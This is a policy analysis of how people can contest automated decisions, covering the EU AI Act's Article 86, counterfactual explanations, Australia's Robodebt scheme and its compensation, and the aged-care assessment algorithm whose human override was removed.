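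Article 86 could help people whom Article 22 doesn't cover. As reproduced in Prighter's *Post-market monitoring, information sharing and market surveillance*, it covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a listed high-risk system, so the right applies even if a human signs the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. One weakness is that the deployer has to give the explanation. A bank can explain how it used a score, but it may know no more about how the score was calculated than OQ's lender did.

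Whether the right already applies is debatable. The Future of Life Institute's *Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* gives Article 86's original start date as 2 August 2026. The article is in the Act's chapter on market surveillance and remedies, not the one on high-risk systems, so postponing the high-risk duties does not clearly postpone it. A lender could argue that the right depends on the system being high-risk, and that the rules for such systems don't apply until December 2027. Deployers would be safer answering requests now.

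Other parts of the Act are clearly in force. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026), providers and deployers must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, and national authorities gained their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. High-risk AI built into regulated products does not have to comply until 2 August 2028. The postponement does not affect the rights that OQ and CK relied on, because those rights come from the GDPR.

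Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament briefing updated in October 2026, notes that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first harmonised standard, on quality management, only in October 2026. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the real problem is that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the postponement only buys time. If that is right, deployers will face the same burden in 2027 unless the EU also changes the duties.

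### The smallest change that reverses a refusal

The CJEU suggested telling CK how different data would have changed her result. Computer scientists call this a *counterfactual explanation*, meaning the smallest change to the inputs that would produce a different decision. If *x* is the applicant's data and *d*(*x*) is the decision, the counterfactual is the *x′* that minimises the distance ‖*x′* − *x*‖, subject to *d*(*x′*) ≠ *d*(*x*).

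Take an invented lender that approves anyone with at least 30 points. The score is twice the monthly income, minus four times the monthly debt payments, plus the number of years at the current address, with income and debt payments in hundreds of euros. An applicant earns €2,400, pays €600 towards debts and moved to her current address two years ago. Her score is 48 − 24 + 2 = 26, so the lender refuses her. If a change of €100 or one year counts as one unit of distance, she could reach 30 points in these ways:

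| Change | Distance |
|---|---|
| Debt payments of €500 instead of €600 | 1 |
| Income of €2,600 instead of €2,400 | 2 |
| Six years at the address instead of two | 4 |

The counterfactual explanation is that the lender would have approved her if her debt payments had been €500. No smaller change or combination of changes would have been enough, but this depends on how the lender measures the size of a change. If cutting debt payments by €100 is three times as hard for her as earning €100 more, the income change is the smaller one.

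This is useful for *recourse*, because she now knows what to aim for, but less so for *contestability*. Suppose her file still includes a €200-a-month loan that she finished repaying last year. Her true debt payments are €400, her correct score is 34, and the lender should have approved her. If the lender tells her that payments of €500 would have been low enough, she may notice the mistake. If it tells her only that she needed an income of €2,600, she may look for extra work to get a loan she already qualifies for. Both statements are true of the model, and the lender chooses which one to give her.

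A much simpler remedy for errors of this kind is to show applicants the data on file and ask whether it is right, as *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) recommends. The CJEU pointed out that CK already had a separate right to access her data and check its accuracy.

Advice on recourse should mention only things a person can change, but someone who suspects discrimination needs counterfactuals that show what would have happened if their race, sex or age had been different. Huang and Grote give the example of a hiring model that would have selected a candidate for interview if they had been a white man, but not if only their race or only their sex had been different. Ruling out this kind of discrimination requires testing combinations of characteristics as well as each one separately. Three yes-or-no characteristics give seven sets of changes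 to test, and ten give 1,023.

### Enough to reopen a case, enough to reverse it

Huang and Grote distinguish two standards of evidence. Evidence meets the *triggering standard* if it shows a serious possibility of error, in which case the organisation should start a review. It meets the *overturn standard* if it is strong enough to justify reversing the decision. They define contestability by the triggering standard, the lower of the two, which seems right for someone who has just received a refusal and has no access to the model.

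The applicant in the example could meet the triggering standard with a letter from her former lender stating that she has repaid her earlier loan. A reviewer would then confirm the repayment, correct the file and run the model again. The new score of 34 would meet the overturn standard, because she would now qualify for the loan she applied for under the lender's own rule.

An ordinary counterfactual explanation rarely shows that a loan refusal was wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, prove that even when a counterfactual conflicts with a sound intuition that similar people should get the same decision, it shows only that the model is wrong about the applicant or someone similar to her. The mistake may have been to approve the similar person, in which case the lender was right to refuse the applicant. Some sharp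 differences between similar people are also justified, such as refusing a loan to a 17-year-old and granting it to an 18-year-old.

They set aside ethical objections, where counterfactuals can be strongest. Huang and Grote argue that if changing only an applicant's race would have reversed a refusal, that alone may be enough grounds to contest it, even if race was not the main factor.

For other disputes, Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that could justify a reversal, including wrong data, as in the example, and relevant information that the model never considered, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. A human reviewer would have to assess the contract, since the model has no input for it.

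The third is *predictive multiplicity*, where models that are equally accurate overall disagree about individuals. It can arise from arbitrary choices that developers make when they train a model. Suppose a lender trains 100 equally accurate models on the same data, and 35 would approve an applicant while 65 would refuse her. At least 35 of the models are wrong about her, whichever answer is correct. So if the lender picked its model at random, the chance of a wrong decision was at least 35%. That is a good reason to review the decision but a weaker reason to reverse it, since most of the models would still refuse her.

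### What deployers say it would cost

Deployers can object that all this takes time and exposes confidential information. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that lenders would have to train several models to a high standard and respond to every new piece of evidence, and that letting applicants test the model could reveal proprietary information. Huang and Grote would let people try a limited number of changes with a caseworker's help, which adds staff costs. They limit the number because unlimited queries might let someone reconstruct the model or infer other people's data. Knowing how the model works also makes it easier to game, especially for people who are already well off. Some critics ask why software should have to meet a standard of transparency that human institutions seldom meet.

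Freiesleben and colleagues answer that if an organisation cannot afford to support people who contest its decisions, it may be questionable whether it should automate them. That is a fair challenge to a lender that saves money by removing staff, but neither paper measures the costs, which differ considerably between the proposals. The GDPR already requires organisations to show people their data, and running the model again with corrected data should take little time. A lender can train a set of alternative models once and use it for every applicant. The cost that grows with the number of disputes is the time staff spend reading new evidence and deciding how much weight to give it.

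The Dun & Bradstreet ruling partly resolves the secrecy objection, since an agency can show its formula to a court without showing it to the customer or competitors. But court proceedings can be slow. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in CK's favour and the CJEU's judgment, and her case then had to go back to the court in Vienna. Supervisory authorities may be able to act faster, because the GDPR lets them demand the information they need from the agency.

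## Robodebt: automated welfare debts in Australia

From about July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used software to look for welfare overpayments, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The software compared tax records with the income that recipients had reported. If someone could not explain a difference, the department demanded money back. Many of these people owed less than it claimed, or nothing. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Federal Court judgment that approved the latest compensation, Beach (2026) called the scheme "a fiasco in public administration".

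Robodebt was simple rule-based automation, not AI, and it did not learn from data. The software spread a person's taxed income evenly over a period and compared the result with the income they had reported. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney (2026) thinks even the term "automated decision-making" is a stretch, because the department mostly automated an existing data match and withdrew the staff who used to investigate the results.

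The scheme is still relevant to AI because an agency owes people much the same duties whether its software uses AI or a simple rule. In the Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, a Senate committee likewise found that AI and older systems raise the same concerns about error, transparency and accountability. Anyone who knew Robodebt's rule could have checked a debt with a calculator, yet the scheme ran for more than four years. A welfare recipient would find it much harder to spot a mistake in a model with millions of learned parameters.

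### How averaging created false debts

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The department had tax data covering longer periods, so it divided the total income evenly among the fortnights, a method called *income averaging*.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefit with no earnings. They correctly report no income while on benefit. Their tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight over 26 fortnights, so they appear to have hidden A$1,000 of income every fortnight they were on benefit.

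The size of the false debt depends on the benefit rules. For example, an invented scheme might pay A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. A fortnightly income of A$1,000 would reduce the benefit to A$150, so the software would calculate an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 over 13 fortnights, for a person who owes nothing.

Someone else might earn A$1,000 in all 26 fortnights, claim the benefit for the same 13 and dishonestly report no income. Averaging would give the same debt of A$5,850, which would be correct in this case. Both people have the same annual total, but a caseworker with their payslips could tell them apart. Averaging works only if income is steady, and Carney points out that the government already held data showing that recipients' incomes often varied.

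The mismatch was a good reason to ask questions, but the department treated it as proof of a debt. In Huang and Grote's terms for contested decisions, it met the triggering standard for a review.

### How the department shed its duties

Officials had warnings before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which set welfare policy, advised that the law required officials to look at actual fortnightly income. In February 2015, ministers were told in writing that the plan would need a change in the law. According to the Royal Commission findings that Beach quotes, the proposal that went to Cabinet soon afterwards did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would stay the same. The government went ahead without changing the law.

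The department then removed most of the human checking. Staff had calculated about 20,000 debts a year by hand, while Robodebt raised 20,000 a week, according to Carney. It can't have kept up that pace for long, because a full year at that rate would have produced more debts than the whole scheme did.

The burden of proof moved to recipients, who owed the debt by default if they did not send enough information to explain the difference. According to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's banking regulator, APRA, the department looked for overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, so some people needed payslips more than five years old. The department recovered the money by deducting it from later benefits, taking tax refunds and drawing on bank accounts.

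All this created a need for help that had not existed under the old process. If half of the 20,000 people in a busy week had each phoned for 30 minutes, their calls would have taken 5,000 hours, or a full 38-hour week for about 130 staff. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended easier contact by phone, online and in person, more face-to-face support and more social workers. It also suggested a national phone line for advocates. These recommendations imply that help was hard to get, but they include no waiting times or counts of unanswered calls.

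People had to go through two internal reviews before an independent tribunal could look at their debt. The department required one of these, a reconsideration by the original decision maker, without any basis in legislation. It also refused to make, or delayed making, the formal decision that a person needed to go to the tribunal. Carney calculates that only one in 2,000 debts, or roughly 400, reached the tribunal.

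This number was hard to establish because the department had not labelled Robodebt cases in its files. To count them for the Royal Commission, staff had to search tribunal files for unusually steady fortnightly earnings, which suggested a Robodebt case. They could not feasibly do the same for internal reviews, so nobody knows how many people gave up after losing one.

The tribunal ruled against the scheme in about 210 cases. The department appealed none of these rulings and did not apply them to other people's debts. The tribunal's first level heard cases in private and did not publish its reasons. An appeal would have led to a public hearing and a ruling that the department might have had to apply to everyone. According to Carney, the Royal Commission found that the department avoided appeals for this reason. Every averaged debt had the same flaw, so a single public ruling could have ended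 the practice years before the Federal Court found it unlawful in November 2019.

### How this compares with other contested systems

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 cases in which people challenged an AI or algorithmic system, and identifies six ways organisations resisted. Robodebt has a parallel for each, though the parallel for the first is weak.

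| Form of resistance | Example from Pi and colleagues | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Denying responsibility | Air Canada claimed that its chatbot was a separate legal entity | The department treated a recipient's failure to disprove a debt as grounds for claiming it |
| Denying or playing down harm | Arkansas officials pointed to patients who had gained home-care hours, when nearly half had lost many | A minister's media strategy undermined the credibility of complaints |
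| Restricting challenges | Arkansas argued that patients must exhaust internal remedies before going to court | The department withheld the formal decisions that people needed for an outside review |
| Justifying the system | The UK prime minister called an exam-grading algorithm "robust" | The government promoted the scheme as a way to protect the integrity of welfare |
| Avoiding scrutiny | Idaho claimed that its formula for care budgets was a trade secret | The department kept its method secret, even from lawyers who challenged it in court |
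| Conceding a little, or late | Arkansas made exceptions for individual patients but resisted wider changes | The department accepted its tribunal losses one at a time and carried on |

Pi and colleagues relied on public sources and chose well-documented cases, so their study can't show how common each response is. Because outsiders could not see the department choosing not to appeal private rulings, the study would also tend to miss this tactic, which probably did the most to prolong Robodebt.

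The study also looks at why some disputes end quickly. The UK government dropped its exam-grading algorithm within the year, when the harm was obvious, responsibility was clear and grades could be awarded another way. Robodebt's victims could also identify the harm and the department responsible, but the alternative, a return to manual checks, would have meant giving up most of the savings the government had budgeted for.

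### What it cost

According to Beach, the department unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The average claim was about A$4,100 and the average recovery was almost A$2,000. Carney, citing the Royal Commission, counts more people (526,000, with 794,000 debts) but gives a similar total of A$1.751 billion, so the two sources probably differ mainly in whom they count.

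| Item | A$ million |
|---|---|
| Expected savings over five years from the package that included Robodebt | 1,700 |
| Agency costs | 971 |
| 2021 settlement | 112 |
| 2026 settlement (maximum) | 548.5 |
| Royal Commission | 30 |

The figures for agency costs and the Royal Commission come from Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*, which gives the savings target as A$1.5 billion. If none of the costs overlap, they total about A$1.66 billion, nearly as much as the whole package was meant to save.

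AAP's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* puts the cost to the government higher, at more than A$2.4 billion. Carney reaches a similar total by including the debts the government had to refund or cancel. But the government had no right to that money, so A$1.66 billion is a better guide to what the scheme wasted. Some of the money recovered may have been for genuine overpayments, but Money magazine reported that nobody knew whether these came close to covering the cost.

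Redress has taken much longer than the scheme itself. In 2020, the government decided to cancel every debt it had based wholly or partly on averaging. A court approved the first settlement in 2021. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the victims' lawyers had not seen. These supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had recklessly ignored the possibility. The government settled before any court tried this claim, and the new evidence helped raise its maximum bill for compensation and legal costs from A$112 million to A$660.5 million.

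Under the 2026 settlement, people who lost money to an unlawful debt can take a fixed payment of A$1,750. Others can get A$1,000 if they show the debt claim harmed them. People with larger losses can ask for an individual assessment and may receive up to A$50,000 for psychiatric injury. Beach noted many documented deaths connected to a Robodebt. People close to those who died can now claim for psychiatric illness if the debt materially contributed to the death. The administrator expects to pay the last claims by the end of July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

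Victims have to register to receive compensation from the settlement. About 116,000 people have done so, far fewer than the 433,000 the department pursued. One objector told the court that vulnerable people were unlikely to realise they had to register, especially as the first settlement had not required it. Any compensation left over goes back to the government. Administration may cost up to A$60 million, or about A$520 for each person registered.

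### What the Royal Commission recommended

Two of the Royal Commission's 57 recommendations deal directly with automated decisions. Recommendation 17.1 is that the government "should consider legislative reform to introduce a consistent legal framework" for automation in its services. Wherever it automates decisions:

- it should provide "a clear path for those affected by decisions to seek review"
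- each department should say on its website that it automates decisions, and explain in plain language how this works
- "business rules and algorithms should be made available, to enable independent expert scrutiny"

Under recommendation 17.2, the government "should consider establishing a body, or expanding an existing body", to "monitor and audit" automated decision-making. The body would examine the technical side of these systems and their effects on "fairness, the avoiding of bias, and client usability".

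Both recommendations ask the government only to *consider* reform, so it could accept them without promising a law or a regulator.

The government has done more to reform the tribunal. A new Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024 and can publish important welfare rulings with the names removed. Its president must report systemic problems to ministers, agencies or a revived Administrative Review Council. If the matter goes to the council, the agency has three months to report what it has done.

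An early test of these powers was another dispute over which fortnights a person's income belonged to. After a tribunal ruling in 2024, officials suspended recovery of the affected debts fairly quickly. The new tribunal referred the matter to the council, its first such referral, but the council declined to hold an inquiry. The powers make it harder to hide a ruling, but the tribunal still can't make one until someone brings it a case.

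### When the law changed and the software did not

Meanwhile, a different fault had developed in the Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises jobseekers who do not meet the conditions of their payments. The framework was introduced in 2018. It uses points, and a phone app shows people whether they are in the green, orange or red zone. According to Carney, the system was unlawful from April 2022 because its automated penalties did not match the legislation.

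The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, reported on the problem in August 2025. The International Ombudsman Institute's *Automation* reports that the system had automatically cancelled people's income support without considering their circumstances. As in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, people could lose their only income before anyone heard their side.

Tests before launch could not have caught this problem, because it arose when the law changed. Someone needed to compare the software with the new legislation and update it. Carney lists reasons the Ombudsman gave for the failure, including policy staff who dominated a weak legal branch, poor coordination with the agency that delivered the payments, and inadequate quality checks. The Royal Commission had criticised many of the same weaknesses in Robodebt.

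The employment department paused some of the cancellations, and in December 2025 it promised that public servants would once again be involved in every decision about penalties. It planned to restart some of the paused parts on 26 October 2026. The tribunal had not detected the fault or referred it to anyone.

### The framework Australia still lacks

The Attorney-General's Department began the government's work on recommendation 17.1 with a consultation paper, *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024). Officials found 46 provisions in existing Acts that authorised automated decisions, some without safeguards. One has let computers make social security decisions since 2001. Robodebt's problem was that officials relied on an average, which the law did not allow whether a person or a computer calculated it.

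The paper makes a reasonable case for automation, since welfare law is complicated and software can apply fixed rules faster and more consistently than staff. Carney mainly criticises it for neglecting monitoring and enforcement. Carney also objects that it asked how to balance transparency against protecting sensitive business processes, when the Royal Commission had attached no such condition. The two positions may not be far apart, because independent experts could examine a fraud-detection rule in confidence, which would satisfy the wording of the Commission's Recommendation 17.1. Carney, however, wants the public to have access to the code on request.

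In July 2026, the government announced that the Attorney-General would lead work on a framework to regulate automated decisions in federal agencies, according to a statement from the Attorney-General's Department. The Nightly's *AI used in public service and federal agencies faces new rules* reported that the industry minister spoke of a clear code of practice for the whole public service. Researchers at ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, pointed out that the Royal Commission had recommended such regulation three years earlier.

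From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must disclose in their privacy policies if they use personal information in significant automated decisions, but they need not explain how the systems work. The government has rejected the Royal Commission's proposal to end the automatic secrecy of Cabinet documents, so it could still keep a future scheme's method secret in those documents.

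On 7 September 2026, the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a private member's bill to put both recommendations into law. The bill, which is not government policy, would require agencies to disclose where they automate decisions, let humans override high-risk decisions, and give people a right to a fast review, according to Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). Chaney argued that the government had acted on an aged-care tool only after complaints, an Ombudsman's investigation and a revolt in the Senate. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reported that groups representing older people and people with disabilities also called for human review.

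The government has written separate automation rules for the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with disabilities. Its 2026 NDIS bill was meant to automate specific administrative actions while keeping human officials involved and preserving people's rights to review. Notices would have to tell people when a computer program had made the decision. Carney describes these provisions as already part of the NDIS Act.

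In a UTS article (2026) written while Parliament was debating the bill, former Human Rights Commissioner Edward Santow and Sarah Sacher objected that it allowed computers to make decisions requiring discretion, such as what support a person needs. They would have had fewer concerns about automating simple calculations. The bill also removed the usual internal review by a more senior officer for automated decisions, so a person who received a wrong decision would know that a computer had made it but would have no right to have a senior official at the agency look at it again. The head of the disability agency could choose to step in, but Santow and Sacher noted that officials use similar powers over visas only in highly exceptional cases.

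## Australian aged care: an assessment result that assessors cannot change

Australian aged care kept its assessors, whereas Robodebt removed the staff who used to check each case. A trained assessor asks an older person about their health and daily life and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital application. An algorithm then sets the level of government-funded care that the person can get at home. Since 1 November 2025, assessors have had to accept that level, even if they think it is clinically wrong.

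The aged-care news site HelloCare (2025) reported that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing insists the system it runs is a rule-based process and not AI. Part of the calculation uses statistical formulas called regression equations, so it is more complicated than Robodebt's averaging.

### From the visit to the notice

The assessor works for an organisation contracted by the department. About 24% of assessments take place by phone and the rest in person. An assessment can last up to three hours if the person has complex needs, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, which covers the department's evidence to a Senate inquiry. The assessor works through set questions and, where relevant, one or more of 11 clinically validated tests and questionnaires. They can also type free-text notes to help them write a support plan afterwards, but the algorithm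 does not use these notes.

The assessor then runs the classification algorithm. *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a set of internal papers from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom of information law, describes the algorithm's three layers. The first covers what the person can do. The second covers how much help they already have with what they can't do. The third adds "compounding factors", which make someone's situation more complex than that of other people with similar abilities and help.

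Depending on the result, the person gets no ongoing home support, qualifies for the basic Commonwealth Home Support Programme, or gets one of the eight levels of Support at Home, the main programme. For Support at Home, a separate algorithm assigns a priority category, which affects how long the person waits for care to start.

An assessment delegate, who has the legal power to decide, checks that the assessor has completed the form properly and approves the classification. The older person receives a notice and has 28 days to ask the department in writing for an internal review. A delegate who finds an error in the assessment can request a correction within 42 days of the decision.

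Julia Atkinson, a department official, told the senators that the assessor's decision is "to run the algorithm" and to confirm that the answers describe the person accurately. This is a real check on the answers, but no human takes a meaningful part in turning them into a level of care. Although the human delegate formally approves the result, that step is in effect a solely automated decision.

### How assessors lost the override

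In a small trial in 2022, in which actors played the older people, assessors could override the result. According to the department's evidence, the government decided in the lead-up to its 2024–25 budget to remove this power. Yet HelloCare found that a departmental guide from May 2025 still allowed assessors to adjust the results.

The assessment organisations learned of the new rule very late. The department prepared talking points for phone calls to them on the eve of the change, and published the updated manual at the same time. Assessors could still override the result to recommend residential care or a short-term service, such as end-of-life care, but they could not move someone from level 3 to level 4 of ongoing home support. According to the papers, this was because section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules sets the criteria for each level and does not let assessors choose a different one.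 There was no exception for First Nations people, although assessors could choose culturally appropriate tests.

The software still has the override button and still prompts assessors for a reason when they use it. The department planned to monitor overrides and raise improper ones with the organisations that employ assessors, as part of managing their contracts, though it promised a "supportive and educational approach" while people adjusted. This gives those organisations a commercial reason to discourage overrides, even when the manual allows them.

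A few weeks earlier, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) had explained why agencies need to be willing to check automated decisions.

### The case for a single result

The department's main argument is fairness. Under the previous Home Care Packages programme, assessors had a lot of discretion, and people with similar needs could get very different amounts of care depending on where they lived and who assessed them. The government's figures come from a July Senate debate, recorded in Hansard's *Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill* (2026). In 2024–25, between 20% and 25% of packages nationally were at level 4, the highest, but the share was as high as 60% in some jurisdictions. By November 2025, recipients had A$4 billion in unspent funds, which makes other people wait longer if the budget is limited.

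This argument is serious because human assessors vary and a fixed formula treats identical answers identically, but the figures are weaker evidence than they look. Senator Penny Allman-Payne of the Greens objected that one area might have more people with complex needs. Unspent money can also mean that a provider had no staff to send. The department could test its claim by using its more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 to compare people in different regions who have similar recorded abilities.

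If the formula gives too little weight to a condition, applying it consistently will underrate the needs of everyone with that condition, wherever they live. The evidence behind the formula therefore matters more than it did when assessors could correct individual results.

The department says it built the algorithm on data from over 22,000 assessments. Opposition senator Anne Ruston told the Senate that, according to the department, the 2023 live trial never tested the algorithm. Both statements can be true, because the three-month trial tested the questions and the department used the answers as data for a classification system.

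The consulting firm Taylor Fry reviewed the trial data, but not the model. Fewer than 3% of participants, or at most about 660 people, completed each of the questionnaires on incontinence and depression, probably because most did not meet the criteria for needing them. Taylor Fry advised that it was prudent to run such a system for a time before letting it determine funding directly. The review's scope did not include whether the system would work well enough to remove the human decision-maker, so the review cannot support that step.

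### What the questions can miss

Aged Care Insite's *Integrated Assessment Tool* reported that assessors say the tool "handcuffs" their professional judgement. Their best evidence concerns motor neurone disease, which progressively weakens the muscles. Two people may need the same help today even though one of them will be unable to stand in a few months. In June 2026 the government announced a priority pathway for people with the disease. Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reported that the tool had repeatedly failed to reflect how urgent such cases were. The government effectively accepted the assessors' point for this diagnosis, but the pathway does not cover people with other illnesses that progress quickly.

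A petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, gives one family's account. The petitioner's partner has a brain tumour that affects their balance and strength, and physiotherapy helps to keep them walking. Under the old programme, the partner was on level 3 of 4. After a reassessment, the algorithm put the partner on level 3 of 8, which the petitioner says provides a fraction of the former support. The couple live on a pension of A$900 a fortnight and cannot afford to make up the difference after paying bills, so they are giving up the physiotherapy. Nobody has independently verified this account. If the algorithm recorded the tumour only through its present effect on daily tasks, the level may not have reflected what would happen once the physiotherapy stopped. A physiotherapist could have told the assessor this, but recording it in a free-text field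 would not have changed the level.

The priority algorithm can do harm even when the assigned level is right. HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) describes a 91-year-old man in Melbourne who died during the ten-month wait the algorithm had given him. The report does not establish that earlier care would have saved him, but the wait meant he never received his package.

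Each of the tool's 11 tests has its own error rate, and Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* argues that these errors compound when the tool combines the tests. The errors can also partly cancel out, depending on the formula. The article's stronger point is that no study has compared the tool's results with the services people later needed and how they fared.

Some assessors get around the rule by adjusting the answers they enter. One told an online forum that, to get better results for clients, they recorded only what a person could not do and left out help from family and friends (HelloCare, 2026). This would work because the second layer of the algorithm takes existing help into account. It also defeats the purpose of the reform, since the result again depends on who does the assessment. In one respect it is worse than an open override, because the audit trail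 will show an older person with no family support and no sign that anyone used their judgement.

### Reviews, complaints and waiting times

The department received 170 requests for review in all of 2024–25. Press reports give two totals for the period since 1 November 2025 because the totals are from different dates. The first column below is from the department's evidence to the Senate inquiry, and the second is from Liao.

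| Internal reviews since 1 November 2025 | At the Senate hearing | Early June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | about 800 | 989 |
| Finalised | 181 | 606 |
| Decision changed | 24 | 132 |
| Decision affirmed | not given | 92 |
| Withdrawn | not given | 215 |
| No legal standing | not given | 102 |
| Finalised, outcome not given | 157 | 65 |
| Still open | about 620 | 383 |

The monthly rate rose roughly tenfold, from 14 to about 140. Liao describes the growth as nearly sixfold, but that compares a full year's total with a total for about seven months. Publicity may explain some of the increase.

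The success rate of reviews depends on which requests are counted. At the time of the hearing, 13% of finalised reviews had led to a different decision, and by June the figure was 22%. Many of these requests were never decided on the merits, but reviewers changed 132 (59%) of the 224 decisions that they did consider on the merits. Some of the 102 requests without legal standing may have come from relatives, because only the older person or a supporter registered with the system can ask for a review. The largest group not decided on the merits, the 215 withdrawals, could include people who got what they needed another way as well as people who gave up or died.

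Complaints are counted separately, and the figures are less precise. The Older Persons Advocacy Network refers to hundreds of complaints since the tool was introduced. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, gave the government more than 150 examples of results it considers wrong, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. Providers have a financial interest in larger packages, but they also see their clients every week.

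Far more people are waiting than have complained. *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, by the national audit office (ANAO), reports that about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025. The average wait outside hospitals was 53.5 days. *Aged care service delivery*, an earlier report by a Senate committee of the Parliament of Australia, puts the number at over 200,000, but it counts people waiting for either an assessment or a package. In July 2026, Allman-Payne gave a figure of 220,000 people "on the waitlist", which she compared with the number of new packages. Most of this queue predates the change to the override, so its size does not measure the algorithm's errors. However, a person who asks for a second assessment may face a long wait.

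### Why a low number of reviews is weak evidence

In March 2026, the Minister for Aged Care, Sam Rae, insisted that complaints were minimal, Aged Care Insite reported. If assessments continued at the 2024–25 pace of about 200,000 a year, the 989 review requests came from fewer than 1% of the people assessed. One could argue that a tool that often gave wrong results would have led to many more requests.

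But the figure leaves out people who are too afraid to be assessed, because they are counted in neither the reviews nor the assessments. Allman-Payne told the Senate about an older couple whose doctor thought they needed more than basic support. They would not ask for an assessment because they were terrified that the algorithm would underrate their needs and leave them unable to afford their care. Their caution is understandable, because the department did not reassess existing recipients when it moved them to Support at Home. Someone who already has a package may therefore prefer to keep it rather than ask for more and risk a lower result.

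Other people will not know they have grounds to ask. Someone who receives level 3 cannot easily tell that they should have received level 5, especially when the rules set out only the first two layers of the algorithm. An older person with dementia may not understand the notice, let alone write to the department within 28 days.

Other people cannot wait for a review. Allman-Payne said that a review takes at least 90 days, and 39% of requests were still open in early June. A person whose condition is getting worse every week may do better to spend their savings on care, move to a nursing home or go to hospital.

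Even a completed review may not test whether the algorithm assigns the right level. Under the department's reading of the rules, nobody can recommend or approve an ongoing level that differs from the tool's result. If this also binds reviewers, they can correct a wrong answer, such as whether someone can climb stairs, but they cannot change the level when the answers are right. The 92 affirmed decisions would then be evidence only that the assessors filled in the forms correctly.

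The reviews also do not prove that the tool is inaccurate. People who ask for a review are more likely to have a wrong result, so the 59% cannot apply to everyone. If it did, about 69,000 of the roughly 117,000 people assessed in those seven months would have the wrong level. If only the 132 changed decisions were wrong, the error rate would be about 0.1%. The review figures do not show where the true rate lies between these extremes.

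The department could estimate how often clinicians disagree with the algorithm by asking independent clinicians to reassess a random sample of 1,000 people without seeing its results. If they disagreed with it in 100 cases, the true rate of disagreement would probably be between 8% and 12%. At three hours each, the reassessments would take 3,000 hours, or about two full-time staff for a year. Clinicians also disagree with each other, so some people would need to see two of them.

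### What the Ombudsman found

The Commonwealth Ombudsman began investigating in April 2026, after a surge in complaints, and reported on 26 October. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman found the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. The law gave assessors no authority to replace the system's decisions, and public information did not adequately explain how the answers led to a result. The Ombudsman also found that the department had not complied with the two Robodebt recommendations on automated decisions, and said the tool would be a "technological black box" unless it became more transparent.

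Department officials had discussed the first of those recommendations before the launch. On 19 October 2025, one wrote in an email that independent experts could examine the algorithm, "as it is not a black box model". The official also acknowledged that the rules did not include the regression equations in the third layer. An expert could follow the formula if they had it, but the department published information about the classification algorithm only on 6 October 2026, almost a year after the algorithm took effect and less than three weeks before the Ombudsman's report. The Ombudsman welcomed the publication, but said it was not yet clear whether outsiders could use the information to reproduce people's results.

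In its response, the department pointed to the 22,000 trial assessments in 2023 and to the 200,000 from 2024–25, which had led to changes in the algorithm. The Ombudsman objected that the department had held its trials and consultations under the previous law, with older versions of the tool.

The Ombudsman did not check whether the results were clinically correct or work out how often they were wrong. MND Australia's *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) had warned in April that an inquiry into complaints alone could miss the central issue. But the finding of unreasonable administration does not depend on an error rate, because an agency that cannot correct a result it knows to be wrong has a faulty process even if such results are rare.

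The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department only noted this recommendation and referred to its own plan for complex cases.

### The override bill and the narrower route

The Senate had already voted for something similar. On 2 July 2026 it passed a bill from Ruston, the Greens and the independent senator David Pocock, with only the governing Labor Party against. The bill would make three changes:

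- assessors could override or adjust the algorithm's result when their clinical judgement told them it was wrong
- notices would have to explain how the assessor used the algorithm and how their own judgement affected the outcome
- anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 could seek a fresh assessment if they believed the algorithm had given them the wrong classification

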